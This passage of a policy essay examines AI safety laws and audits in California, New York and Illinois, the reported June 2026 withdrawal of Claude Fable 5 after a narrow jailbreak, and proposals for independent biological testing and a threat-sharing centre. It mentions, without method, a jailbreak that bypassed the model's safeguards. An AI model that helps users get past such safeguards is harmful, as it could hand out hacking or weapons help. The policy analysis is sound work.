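The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue at which the main duties begin. Lawmakers cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million late in the process. If loosening a classifier in breach of its framework would bring a company $5 million of extra business, and the state had a one in five chance of finding out, the expected fine for one violation would be $200,000. A company that complied would do so mainly for other reasons, such as its reputation or fear of stricter laws.

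### Laws and promises on auditors

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual audits as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. The auditor must have access to experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act, but the company can require the auditor to read them on company premises and take no notes.

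Anthropic's own policy requires an outsider to read the hidden parts only once a model crosses a threshold for automated research, while the Illinois law requires it without that condition. But the auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the act, including its duty to follow its own framework, so a company whose framework assumes too few attackers can pass the audit with safeguards that are too weak. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, which gives a good auditor a reason to ask whether the classifiers run everywhere they should.

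California considered requiring audits before Illinois did. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, one version of SB 53 required them every year from 2030, which would have given a young auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require audits. Illinois's start date is two years earlier than the one California considered, which is ambitious given the shortage of independent weapons specialists.

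Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, concern auditors. SB 813 originally proposed that the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and that developers of certified models get some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct. Legal protection would give companies a strong financial reason to seek certification, but they could choose the most lenient certifier. A register could help exclude dishonest auditors, but those who remain may still know too little biology to judge a threat model. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar certification scheme, in which companies would voluntarily submit their systems to expert bodies to earn a seal of approval.

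Even a voluntary audit can have legal consequences under existing state laws. California could fine a developer for falsely claiming that an outside auditor had approved its safeguards against weapons misuse, because the claim would be a misleading statement about how the developer manages catastrophic risk. The state could not fine a developer for not hiring an auditor, unless the developer had promised in its framework to hire one.

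### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the federal government went much further than any state law allows and forced a leading model off the market. Officials feared that users could bypass Claude Fable 5's safeguards and use the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, the underlying model. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using Fable. Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide, presumably because it couldn't check its users' nationalities in that time.

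Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, dates the intervention to 12 June and adds that Anthropic took down Mythos as well. The company objected that the trigger was a narrow jailbreak, one that worked on only a limited range of requests. It restored both models on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. The Commerce Department has lifted its restrictions but keeps the right to reimpose them.

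Anthropic's objection would be stronger for biological weapons than for hacking. By the reasoning in its February report, a jailbreak that unlocks only a few answers may not help a biological attacker much. A hacker may need only one working method of attack, and can use it the same day. A narrow jailbreak might therefore have been harmless or serious, depending on what it unlocked.

Neither Anthropic nor the government published which requests the jailbreak unlocked, how reliably it worked, or how much skill it took. The government also didn't publish the level of robustness it would have accepted. Without this information, outsiders couldn't tell after the restoration whether Anthropic had fixed a dangerous weakness or officials had decided that it wasn't dangerous after all.

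Officials used undisclosed evidence to judge how robust a company's safeguards were, and they had no set procedure. SecureBio describes informal, back-channel talks, and Hersman compares the episode to a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went. The concern was mainly about cyberattacks, but officials would face the same problem with a model that could help make a weapon. In this case, officials may have had good reason to hide a working jailbreak while it was still dangerous. That reason would not justify withholding the standard they applied, or a general account of the test results once the company had fixed the weakness.

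### Proposals for a standing process

SecureBio wants the government to build a process before a model with dangerous biological abilities forces another hurried decision. It proposes that the government require independent biological tests of any model it buys or uses. Developers that submit their models to testing and fix the problems found would get some protection from lawsuits. Standard tests would make the results comparable between models and over time. A national system of managed access would keep advanced biological abilities from unverified users by default, instead of leaving each company to decide.

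SecureBio develops such tests, so it would probably gain work from this plan. The plan still addresses a gap, because companies now often set the scope of outside testing themselves and don't have to act on the findings.

Hersman, a researcher at GovAI who once directed the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where government and company experts with security clearances would share secret intelligence and test models against it. Officials could tell a company how real groups try to get weapons, which would add evidence to a threat model that now rests largely on expert judgement. Companies would report suspicious patterns, dangerous prompts and worrying test results, but not identifiable user records. The centre would start with biology.

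Export-control and antitrust law can both hinder this exchange. Export controls restrict sharing information that could help spread weapons, so a company that passes on a dangerous finding risks civil or even criminal penalties, and staying silent can be safer. Competing companies that pool information may also risk violating antitrust law. Hersman thinks a formal body with a clear mandate would reduce both problems, although some export rules might need new legislation.

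Neither proposal would have fully settled the Fable dispute. SecureBio acknowledges that policymakers would still have to decide who can declare that a model has crossed a threshold and what should happen next. Hersman wants a firewall that stops officials from using shared threat information to punish companies. The firewall would make companies more candid, but officials who learned through the centre that a safeguard had failed might need separate evidence before they could restrict the model. A working process would also need a named decision-maker, a deadline that leaves the company time to reply, and a later review by someone with access to the secret evidence.

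### The main objections

Mandatory testing has fixed costs, which burden small developers most. The state laws largely avoid this by exempting companies below the revenue limit from the framework duties, and New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of running the system. But attackers can choose the model with the weakest safeguards, which may come from a small company. California's lawmakers recognised that smaller developers' models might become dangerous and that another law might then be needed. Until such a law passes, a government laboratory that tested small companies' models for free would reduce the danger at less cost to them than mandatory testing.

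Giving officials more secrets also creates more places where leaks can happen. The state laws limit this risk by exempting incident reports from public records requests, and California and Illinois restrict reports on internal use to staff who need them. Hersman would also keep the group small, since clearances are slow and only US citizens can get them. That would exclude many people at AI companies, so she suggests giving them less sensitive versions of the findings. For threat models, a state could use the arrangement Illinois already allows for auditors and send an official to read the full text at the company's office, so that the state holds no copy that could leak.

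The hardest objection to a legal limit based on today's tests is that it could stay in force longer than the quality of the tests justifies. On SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index, which combines scores on several biological tests, some newer models score lower than older ones from the same family because they refuse more of the questions. A law that set its limit by that score could treat a more capable model as less dangerous, even though the model's abilities would be available to anyone who got past the refusals. One reader asked SecureBio how a higher score would show that a non-expert had become more dangerous in a real laboratory, a question that the Active Site trial also didn't settle.

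Lawmakers can let an agency choose and update the tests. California has taken a small step in this direction by requiring its Department of Technology to review the definitions of covered models and developers every year from 2027. Legislation could still set the parts of the process that don't depend on the current state of the science, such as who gets access to a model before release, how long they have, and which results the company must respond to.
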